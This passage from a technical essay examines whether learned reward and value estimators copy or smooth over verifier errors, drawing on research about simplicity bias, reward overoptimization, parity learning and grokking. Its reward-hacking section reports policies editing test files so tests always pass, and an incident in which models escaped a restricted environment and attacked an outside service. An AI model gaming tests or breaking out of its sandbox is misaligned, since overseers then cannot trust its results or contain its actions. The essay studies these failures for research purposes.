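An experiment in the same paper comes close to version B. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors, so eight bits are enough to specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule. For rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly to its minimum. For rule 54, it kept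 falling slowly as the models learned more structure. For rule 30, which produces chaotic behavior, the models made no progress, even though a few lines of code could have generated every label.

When the task was only eight steps of rule 30, a model reached the lowest possible loss. The programs for eight and 48 steps are almost the same length, so length cannot explain why training succeeded only with eight. The longer computation may not fit in the network, or it may fit but be too hard for training to find. Standard training provably fails to find some short rules.

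Epiplexity can also be estimated from an ordinary training run. The simpler of two methods takes the loss on each new training example, subtracts the final loss, and adds up the differences, which gives the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose an estimator that already knows the truth needs 2,000 labels to learn the period rule. Its loss would stay at 0.286 bits per label until then and drop to zero, for an area of about 570 bits. In version C the loss would stay at 0.286 on new labels, so the area would be zero. Finzi and colleagues call this method a heuristic. A more rigorous method, which trains one network on another's samples, usually gives estimates several times smaller but mostly ranks data sets in the same order.

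They also argue that as the computing budget grows, epiplexity typically increases and time-bounded entropy decreases. One estimator can therefore learn an error that another smooths over. An error that looks random to a small network may follow a rule that a larger one can find.

### Whether networks prefer simple functions

The compression argument applies to neural networks only if training favors short descriptions, and there is evidence that it tends to. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied small networks that take seven binary inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They set the weights at random many millions of times and counted how often each function appeared. By their estimate, the probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude, and all the common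 functions were simple by a measure based on compressibility. The same networks generalized poorly when trained on complex targets.

That work could not rule out that some other property of the networks explained their success, because the preference for simplicity was hard to change. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, weakened the preference in networks with the tanh activation function by starting from larger random weights. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors on those, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse.

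The strength of the preference for simple functions matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. In the networks that generalized well, the probability of a function f fell roughly as 2^(−K(f)). This cancels that growth, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. Where the preference was weaker, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average one, but that did not offset the number of complex functions.

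A probability of 2^(−K(f)) for each function f could explain why a learner would compress. The negative logarithm of this probability is K(f), the length of the model, so choosing functions by this probability and their fit to the data means favoring a small two-part total. Mingard and colleagues combined the two factors in a calculation that predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. In the strongly biased networks, the most common result was a function simpler than the target, as expected of a learner that drops details.

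However, they trained the networks until the training error was zero. An estimator trained that way reproduces all 5,000 errors on the answers in its training set, so simplicity can affect only its predictions on new answers. They did the same in their tests with images of digits, corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels on 1,000 training images and training to 100% accuracy on the corrupted set. Networks with the stronger bias toward simplicity still did better on new images, but the advantage shrank as the share of corrupted labels grew. This is evidence that networks can memorize arbitrary errors without turning them into a broad rule, not that they fail to memorize them.

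The closest tests of the theory have also been on very small networks. Mingard and colleagues could not do the full calculation for images, and they expect much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from additional biases that the optimizer introduces.

### Training does not count bits

The usual training loss contains only the second part of the two-part code. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that it does not penalize the length of the model. Standard penalties on large weights do not correct this, because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits. In their encoding, 0.02234 is more complex than 0.1 because it is written as a longer fraction.

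They tested the difference on artificial languages, such as strings of matched parentheses, for which they had networks that reproduced the true probabilities exactly. When they continued to train three of these networks by gradient descent, the networks moved away from the perfect solution and did worse on test data, with or without the usual penalties. In a separate experiment, they replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary search. On matched parentheses, the search with only a size limit fitted accidents of the sample, ending with a training loss 2.5% below that of the true distribution and a test loss 15.1% above it. When the search also penalized description length, the test loss stayed within 0.1% of the optimum.

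Penalizing description length may not be enough if the optimizer cannot find the short solution. Shaw and colleagues used Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. They set the weights of one network by hand. It took about 870 bits to encode and was perfectly accurate on strings of unfamiliar lengths. They then trained another from random weights, with a loss that included description length. It got every training example right, but it took about 2.8 million bits to encode and was only 60.4% accurate on the unfamiliar lengths. Training without the length penalty gave slightly lower accuracy, 56.4%.

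These results count against the compression argument in two ways. If training does not penalize storage, an estimator may memorize errors whenever it has the capacity, even though doing so compresses nothing. And if training misses short solutions, it may also miss a short rule that describes the errors, so that the estimator smooths over errors a better compressor would have learned. Smoothing would then be more common than the bit count implies, though not because it compresses better.

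Defenders of the argument have a partial reply when the estimator sees each label only once. Finzi and colleagues' simpler method uses a known way of encoding data with a network, in which each example is encoded using the network's current prediction and the network is then trained on it. The total length of the encoding is the sum of the losses along the way, so in a single pass over the data, gradient descent is working on an actual description length. Memorizing an arbitrary error doesn't reduce that length, because the label never comes up again, while learning the period rule reduces it for the rest of the run. The reply does not cover estimators that train on a small data set many times.

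### Simple and complex reward hacks

In April 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied similar reasoning to *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend. Millidge classifies hacks by how complex the policy that carries them out is, relative to the policy the designers want. A complex hack might be a long, random-looking sequence of joystick movements that makes an Atari emulator malfunction and award points, but works nowhere else. A simple hack would be to find the test file and edit it so that the tests always pass. That takes one sentence to describe and works on almost any programming task.

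Millidge compares complex hacks to overfitting. Because networks favor simple functions, a larger model trained on more varied tasks should be less likely to settle on complex hacks, and ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, should help. But the same preference makes simple hacks more likely. If editing the tests is simpler than solving the problem and at least as well rewarded, the intended behavior is only *metastable*, meaning that it can persist for a while, but enough exploration will eventually lead the model to the hack. Millidge suggests limiting how far training can move the policy or making the hack harder than the task.

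Millidge presented these as early thoughts, without experiments. They are also about policies, whereas the question here is about estimators. The two kinds of complexity can differ, since a verifier error may be easy to describe but hard for a policy to trigger. The distinction still applies to estimators in one important case. If a verifier accepts every program that comes with edited tests, "the tests have been edited" is a short rule that explains many labels. By the bit count, an estimator that sees such cases often enough should learn to give them high scores, and a cut-off of 0.5 will not correct the error.

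By August 2026 Millidge had concluded that the hacks appearing in the most advanced models were of the simple, general kind. The main evidence was an incident at OpenAI in which models broke out of their restricted environment and attacked an outside service that might have held the answers. Millidge thought the models had learned that such methods were useful in general, and now preferred to call the problem a misspecified reward, because the policy had correctly found what the reward function scored highly. Millidge expected learned reward models to catch many obvious hacks but thought they could also generalize wrongly. One incident at one company is weak evidence of how common each kind of hack is. But if Millidge is right about the trend, policies mostly exploit errors that compress well, and the compression argument gives no reason to expect an estimator to smooth those away.

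## The case that smoothing adds errors of its own

In the compression argument, smoothing is harmless because the average that replaces an arbitrary error is usually close to the truth. This was guaranteed in the running example by the assumption that the estimator can always tell right answers from wrong ones, which no real estimator can do. Defenders of a third position accept that estimators drop most arbitrary errors, but argue that an estimator also makes errors the verifier never made. They argue that where these errors occur depends on the estimator's own features and training data, and that a policy optimized against the estimator will find them.

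### How an average becomes an error

Suppose an estimator can't distinguish between twenty training outputs, nineteen of them right and one wrong, and the verifier scored all twenty correctly. The best single prediction for the group is 0.95, so the wrong output gets 0.95 even though the verifier gave it 0. The estimator is right on average as long as the proportion of wrong outputs stays the same. If the policy starts to write mostly wrong ones, perhaps because they are easier to produce, they still get 0.95.

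Selection adds to the problem. An estimate that is too high is more likely to be the highest one, so a policy that searches for high scores tends to find overestimates.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, make the merging of unlike outputs the basis of a general account of reward hacking, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. They suppose that what people want from an output y to a prompt x depends on many features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, so that the true objective is r\*(x, y) = f(z; x, y). Nobody can measure all of z, so training uses an evaluator

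e(x, y) = C(z; x, y),

where C is a compression operator that turns the features into a single score. Different values of z can produce the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might both get full marks. Training then pushes the policy toward whichever outputs earn a high score most cheaply, and the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other as training goes on.

Compression does harm only when it gives the same score to outputs that deserve different ones. Different outputs can deserve the same score, since the ideal verifier V\* gives every right answer a 1, however different the answers are.

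The hypothesis also concerns a different compression from the one in the previous section, namely the step that turns human aims into a score. A test suite is already the product of that step. A value estimator adds a second step, in which a network learns the suite's verdicts from a sample. A fabricated proof with the right final answer gets past an answer checker because of the first step. The second step adds a new error when the network cannot distinguish a wrong answer from right ones, so that the answer gets past the estimator even though the checker rejects it. Wang and colleagues list limited model capacity, which could apply to either step, among the causes of compression. But their formula leaves C unspecified, so it does not predict which outputs an estimator will treat as the same.

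### Critics on unfamiliar outputs

On AI alignment forums, the third position usually concerns critics. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade (2026) imagines a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. The critic's input is the internal states of another network, which predicts how the user will reply. Skade expects the critic to learn a function that predicts reward well and is simple for a neural network, though perhaps not for a person. That function may be a "messy kludge of patterns" that works on the training data but ranks unfamiliar options strangely.

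Skade also argues, as Christiano and colleagues do, that mistakes in the ratings favor a critic that predicts the judge over an honest one. This is compatible with the kludge, since a critic could copy the raters' mistakes on familiar outputs and still behave strangely on unfamiliar ones. Skade calls the kludge plausible but offers no experiment. The imagined critic is also trained from scratch, whereas reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, which already has many features that people would recognize.

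A reader commenting below the essay suggests that critics might learn cruder concepts than networks that model the world, because reward is a single number and so has much less structure to learn from. Another reader replies that the number can carry a lot of information over a whole training run. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, 100,000 verdicts carry at most 100,000 bits. Many different functions fit that many verdicts but disagree elsewhere, and the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

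*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* emphasizes an opposing effect, in which learning keeps making the value function a better predictor of the reward function and so pushes the system toward exploiting flaws in the reward function itself. If a critic overrates a strange output, the policy tries it, the verifier scores it, and the next update lowers the estimate. A critic that receives new scores throughout training can therefore correct many of its overestimates. Its underestimates may last longer, because the policy avoids outputs with low estimates and so collects few scores for them. A reward model that stays fixed during policy training corrects neither kind of error.

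### Low test error and high regret

Engineers often judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low *regret*, even in the worst case. Regret is how much true reward the resulting policy loses compared with the best possible one. But the paper also proves that, for any fixed test error, realistic data distributions exist for which a reward model with that error can still lead to high regret. This happens mainly because the policy's outputs move away from the data on which the error was low.

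A small example shows how both results can hold. The smoothing learner's score is off by 0.05 on every answer. If it instead gives 0.99 to one unusual kind of wrong answer, which includes a long list of supposed checks and makes up one in 100,000 test answers, its average error rises to 0.0500094. No ordinary test would detect the difference. But a policy that maximizes the score will now write only these wrong answers, so its regret rises from 0 to 1, the highest possible value.

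An estimator with a low enough average error on test answers must score every right kind of answer above every wrong kind. For a wrong kind to score at least as high as a right one, the estimator's errors on the two must add up to at least 1. If every kind makes up at least 1% of the test answers, the average error is then at least 0.01, so an average error below 0.01 rules this out. If some kinds make up only one answer in 100,000, the same guarantee requires an error below 0.00001. Text varies in so many ways that much rarer kinds exist, and no practical test error would be low enough to cover them all.

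The usual safeguard is to keep the policy close to its starting point, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar problems persist under such constraints. In the example, if the starting policy writes the overrated kind of answer once in 100,000 answers, switching to it entirely requires a KL divergence of log 100,000, or about 11.5. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, can also select an overrated answer without any training. The chance that the n answers include at least one of the overrated kind is 1% for n = 1,000 and 45% for n = 60,000.

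### The gold reward model experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) ran the founding experiment on this problem, using a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the judge. The gold model compared pairs of responses to written instructions and always chose the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these choices from up to 90,000 comparisons. The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

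The gold model stands in for the verifier, and its labels are deterministic. Any disagreement between a smaller model and the gold model is therefore the smaller model's own error, even where the gold model is wrong. One of the paper's examples shows both this kind of error and an error the two models share. The question is what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten candidates, a reward model with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From a hundred, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Choosing the tornado was the small model's own error, but both models wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge.

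Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain from optimization rises faster when α is larger and starts to decline earlier when β is larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n, where the gain is α²/4β, and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where the gain is βd. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

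Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size. More data also helped, but models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons repeatedly made little difference. The loss on held-out comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

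Random inaccuracy alone would not explain the decline. Suppose an estimate is the sum of the true score X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting outputs whose estimate is one point higher then raises their expected true score by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score, each point of estimated improvement brings 0.8 points of real improvement. The estimate overstates the gain, but further optimization never lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true score mainly to outputs unlike the training data, though they did not measure this cause separately. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

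A later experiment supports the role of simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preferences. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from length. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Because these methods have no separate reward model, the results are only indirect evidence about how one learns.

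The gold experiments show that estimators have errors of their own and that optimization exploits them. They do not show that smoothing causes those errors, because too little data or too small a network could also cause them. An estimator may also have less trouble copying an answer checker than a gold model, at least when the estimator's input includes everything the checker uses. An answer checker is a short program. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the estimator to imitate human preferences, which they assume are too complex for a finite network to capture.

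### What newer experiments have changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their estimators have 0.6 to 4 billion and learn from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each estimator, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that n grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

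The formula comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate for a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, the data limit the gain, and optimizing harder cannot increase it. The recommended K therefore grows only with that logarithm. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit on the gain by only 37%.

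For the smallest estimator, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that case hardly separates the two, though the larger estimators favored the square root more clearly. The theory also models only memorization, since a comparison in it gives no information about responses other than those compared. Real reward models generalize, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts, so the theory does not fully explain why the formula fits their results.

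They also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawn once and then kept fixed. About a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's actual preference, and no pattern identified which ones. The peak gain still followed nearly the same kind of curve. This fits the view that estimators can average over arbitrary errors. The limit on useful optimization does not require those errors, because it also appeared with clean labels.

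*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. The judges were generative models that compared short stories, some giving only a verdict and others writing out their reasoning first. A judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold model, the standard of correctness for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than the verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak performance. In a separate comparison, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

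The regret theorem allows this mismatch, but the evidence for its cause is weak. The two groups of judges also differed in how they learned, and the gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When a different judge compared the resulting stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, too few to settle the matter. High gold scores also did not mean varied writing, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side shared the same opening line.

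The benefit of a larger estimator is better supported. Among verdict-only judges used to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, gave the best results. The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two policy sizes. With the reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Steps and KL divergence are different measures, so these results do not directly conflict.

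### Whether retraining removes these errors

An obvious reply is that engineers can retrain the estimator. If the policy moves to outputs that the estimator overrates, the judge can score those outputs and the next estimator can learn from them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning would predict. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

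k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. It reduces the losses that grow with distance but does not change α, so it does not reduce errors that act like independent noise. Each extra round also helps less, because log k rises by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the estimators 70 or 160 million. The gap between the estimator's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, though some overoptimization remained under every method. Most methods improved little after the third round, and training each new estimator on the data from all rounds worked best. At a KL divergence above about 200, the gold scores of first-round policies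 fell below zero, while those of fourth-round policies stayed positive.

Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better estimator may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already exploited a worse one. The models were small, and it is unclear from four rounds where a longer process would end.

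Retraining also requires a judge that can score the new outputs. An answer checker cannot score outputs on new problems without reference answers, so engineers cannot use it to correct a reward model's mistakes on those problems.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that evaluators and policies often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. The gold experiments cannot test this because they treat the gold model's score as the truth. Likewise, new labels from a verifier V can correct the estimator where it differs from V, but not where V differs from V\*.

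Retraining may teach the estimator verifier errors that it had smoothed over. In the earlier example, the semicolon rule covered too few errors to be worth storing, but it would become worth learning if a later policy ended thousands of answers with a semicolon.

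## Which error rules a network can learn exactly

The number of errors determines whether a rule like the semicolon one is worth learning, but not whether training can find it. An estimator can reproduce an error on new outputs only if its input contains everything the rule depends on, the network can compute the rule, and gradient descent reaches weights that compute it, which happens quickly for some kinds of rule and never for others.

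| Error rule | Example: the verifier reverses its score if... | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | the answer ends in a period | Having enough examples |
| Numeric threshold | the answer is 10,000 or more | Locating the exact boundary |
| Parity of a few bits | the answer has an odd number of three formatting features | A long stretch of training without visible progress |
| Parity of many bits | the answer's text, in binary, has an odd number of 1s | Gradients that hardly depend on the rule |
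| Cryptographic function | a hash of the answer with a secret key is divisible by 20 | No efficient method can predict it |

### Keywords and thresholds

A keyword error is easy to learn because a single visible feature identifies it. With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the network's raw output (the number it converts into the probability p) down in proportion to p − V. In version A of the running example, a smoothing learner gives 0.95 to every right answer, so p − V is 0.95 for the one right answer in twenty that ends in a period and −0.05 for the others. These pushes cancel over all right answers, but not on a weight that affects only right answers ending in a period. In a batch of 1,000 right answers, about 50 push that weight in the same direction, each with p − V close to its maximum of 1.

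When a verifier's error depends on a threshold, an estimator must also learn where the threshold is. Suppose it has learned that the verifier accepts off-by-one answers when the numbers are large and rejects them when they are small. With 1,000 labeled examples, it can only place the threshold somewhere between the largest rejected number and the smallest accepted one. On average, about 0.2% of new examples from the same source will fall in that gap. The estimator can match the verifier outside the gap, but the labeled examples don't determine which answers the verifier accepts inside it.

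### Parity and the missing gradient

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is easy to state and hard to learn. The label indicates whether a chosen subset of the d input bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Parities over two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that uses only 49 of the 50 relevant bits predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed what this does to the gradient. Let H be a family of possible rules, each with outputs +1 and −1, of which any two agree exactly half the time. Such rules are *orthogonal*. For a network with weights w, let ∇F_h(w) be the gradient of the expected loss when h is the true rule. The variance of this gradient, as h ranges over the family, satisfies

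Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of rules and G(w)² bounds the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights.

For squared loss, the gradient is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) g(x), where p(x) is the network's output, g(x) is its derivative, and h is the true rule. Only the average of h(x) g(x) depends on h, and this average is the component of g in the direction of h. Because the rules are orthogonal, the squares of these components add up to at most G², however many rules there are. The average square over the |H| rules is therefore at most G²/|H|.

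The square root of the bound gives the typical difference that the choice of rule can make to the gradient:

| Possible rules | Number of rules | Typical difference, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of any of 10 bits | 1,024 | At most 0.03 |
| Parity of 3 out of 100 bits | 161,700 | At most 0.0025 |
| Parity of 10 out of 100 bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ | At most 0.00000024 |
| Parity of any of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | At most 0.0000000000000009 |

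Training estimates the gradient from a sample, and with n examples the sampling error is about G/√n. The network therefore needs roughly as many examples as there are possible rules to distinguish the true rule from the others, which is about a thousand if the rule can be any parity of 10 bits and 10³⁰ if it can be any parity of 100. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding alone would hide the difference in the last row.

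The bound also applies to larger and deeper networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network wide enough to compute every parity of its input. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training still fell as the number of bits grew, and at about 30 bits it did no better than chance.

The theorem concerns a rule drawn at random from a large family, whereas a verifier has one fixed rule. Some fixed parities are learnable with the right network. For example, a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer cannot learn any fixed parity above a certain size when training adds small perturbations to gradient descent. This result does not cover the deep networks used as reward models.

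The bound also applies to the expected gradient, which averages over all inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual inputs. Each correct label gives a linear equation in the unknown choice of bits, so a little over 100 of them are usually enough to solve for a parity of 100 bits by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations.

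Learning can also be difficult when the loss has no bad local minima to trap training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a network built as a binary tree, which can compute the parity of n bits with n − 1 small identical parts. Its loss has no such minima, but from one point where the network has half learned the parity, every downhill path has order at least n/2, so the loss around that point is almost flat when n is large.

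Intermediate steps can make parity much easier to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to look at several pictures of sloping lines and give the parity of the number that sloped upward. The network learned far faster with labels for the individual pictures than with only the final answer, and for larger sets of pictures it failed to learn without those labels. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a related result for transformers that write out intermediate steps. A generative estimator might therefore learn a parity error that a discriminative one cannot, though a verifier that returns only a verdict supplies no labels for the steps.

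### Parities of a few bits

Gradient descent does find the rule when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities, which depend on k of the n input bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of input bits. Identifying the right one takes about 14 bits of information, so a few dozen examples would be enough in principle. Gradient descent needs far more, about n^O(k) steps, which is close to the known lower limit for methods of its kind.

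The experiments used a rule that depends on two to four of 10, 20 or 30 input bits. They covered fifteen network configurations, most with non-standard activation functions or architectures. For every combination of configuration, input size, number of relevant bits, batch size, starting weights and loss function, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also learned the rule but needed larger batches. For larger inputs, training time grew faster than the trend for small inputs.

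In most configurations, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the beginning, and training amplifies this difference long before accuracy improves. Random search doesn't explain the delay, because it would succeed most often at the start, and Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. An estimator tested during the plateau would smooth over the error, but the same estimator might reproduce it exactly some thousands of steps later.

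Version A of the running example is also a parity of two bits: whether the answer is right and whether it ends in a period. It is easier to learn than the parities in these experiments, where each bit is 1 half the time. Few answers end in a period, so correctness alone predicts 95% of the labels.

Sparse parities are harder to learn when the labels contain other errors, because Gaussian elimination fails when some of the equations are wrong. Barak and colleagues note the common belief that, with even very little noise, every method needs about n^Ω(k) steps. A verifier with a parity error and a few mistakes in its answer key would therefore be much harder to copy than one with the parity error alone.

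### Functions that look random to every efficient learner

Gradient descent fails to learn parity, though some other algorithms can learn it. Cryptography supplies rules that no efficient algorithm can learn. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) defined *pseudorandom functions*, a family with one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a truly random one, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs.

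Their construction uses a pseudorandom generator whose output is twice as long as its seed. The function's key is the first seed, and the generator runs once for each bit of the input. After each run, the left half of the generator's output becomes the next seed if the bit is 0, and the right half does if it is 1. The half selected after the last run is the function's output. A 100-bit input takes only 100 runs, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

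Suppose a verifier reverses its score whenever a pseudorandom function gives a number divisible by 20. If an efficient learner could predict these reversals on new answers better than the 5% base rate allows, anyone could use it to distinguish the function from a truly random one. They would train the learner on some of the function's outputs and test it on others, and it would beat the base rate only if the function were pseudorandom. By definition, no efficient method can distinguish the two, so if pseudorandom generators exist, no such learner exists, whatever its architecture or training method. The estimator's best feasible score for a right answer it has not seen is therefore 0.95.

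This guarantee requires a secret key, which the fixed hash function in version B lacks. Someone who guessed which hash it was could confirm the guess with a few hundred labels. Gradient descent can't test whole programs in this way, and the cellular-automaton experiments of Finzi and colleagues suggest that it will not find the hash.

Looking random to a person is a much weaker property. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) studies a common family of generators that multiply the previous number by a constant, add another constant, and take the remainder after dividing by a modulus m. Trained transformers could continue a sequence with unfamiliar constants after seeing its start, for a fixed modulus as large as 2³². *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) extended this to generators that scramble each number before releasing it.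 The models could predict the sequence even when given only one bit of each output. The number of terms they needed grew with the square root of m, so quadrupling m doubled it.

These models could use consecutive outputs. A value estimator usually scores outputs one at a time, in no particular order, so it has less information to learn from. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) tested a setting closer to this. Its networks were trained to predict encrypted text from the original, and they succeeded only on ciphers weaker than three rounds of DES, an old encryption standard that uses sixteen. The networks were simple, so three rounds is probably not the limit for current models, but the result shows how quickly repeated scrambling removes any pattern that training can use.

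Few verifiers contain cryptography, though a test suite could have a similar effect if it chose its random test inputs by hashing the submitted program. Whether a faulty program passed would then depend partly on the hash. In most cases, the errors that no estimator can predict will be arbitrary ones, such as mistyped reference answers.

### From memorization to the exact rule

A network that has memorized all its training labels may later learn the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer to fill in a table of divisions modulo 97. The numbers appeared as unrelated symbols, so the network had no information about their size or order. The network trained on half the table and was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a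 million. The researchers called this delayed improvement *grokking*.

One of their tasks resembles a verifier with a rule-like error. The network had to divide x by y if y was odd, but subtract y from x if y was even. It learned this as well, including for pairs outside the training set. A systematic exception therefore doesn't prevent exact learning, at least when the exception covers about half the cases. An exception that covers 5% of cases appears in far fewer training examples.

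The same network failed to learn other short formulas. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it did not generalize within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table. It memorized the examples instead, and Power and colleagues remark that to such a model "the data is effectively random". An error that followed this formula would be arbitrary for that network, although a programmer could write the formula in one line.

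Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes once it has found the rule. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. For a frequency k it computes the sines and cosines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, combines them with the usual trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

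cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The sum of cosines is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b modulo 113. The main network used five frequencies, whose waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Removing those five reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. The network's scores only approximate a sum of cosines, but the right answer still gets the highest score. An estimator could likewise match all of a verifier's verdicts without exactly matching its scores of 0 and 1.

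Training went through three phases. The network first memorized the examples, then built the circular mechanism while the memorized answers still dominated, and finally lost the memorized answers because of *weight decay*, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Test accuracy jumped only in the final phase, after the mechanism was in place. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which differences in the random starting weights determine which features remain after training.

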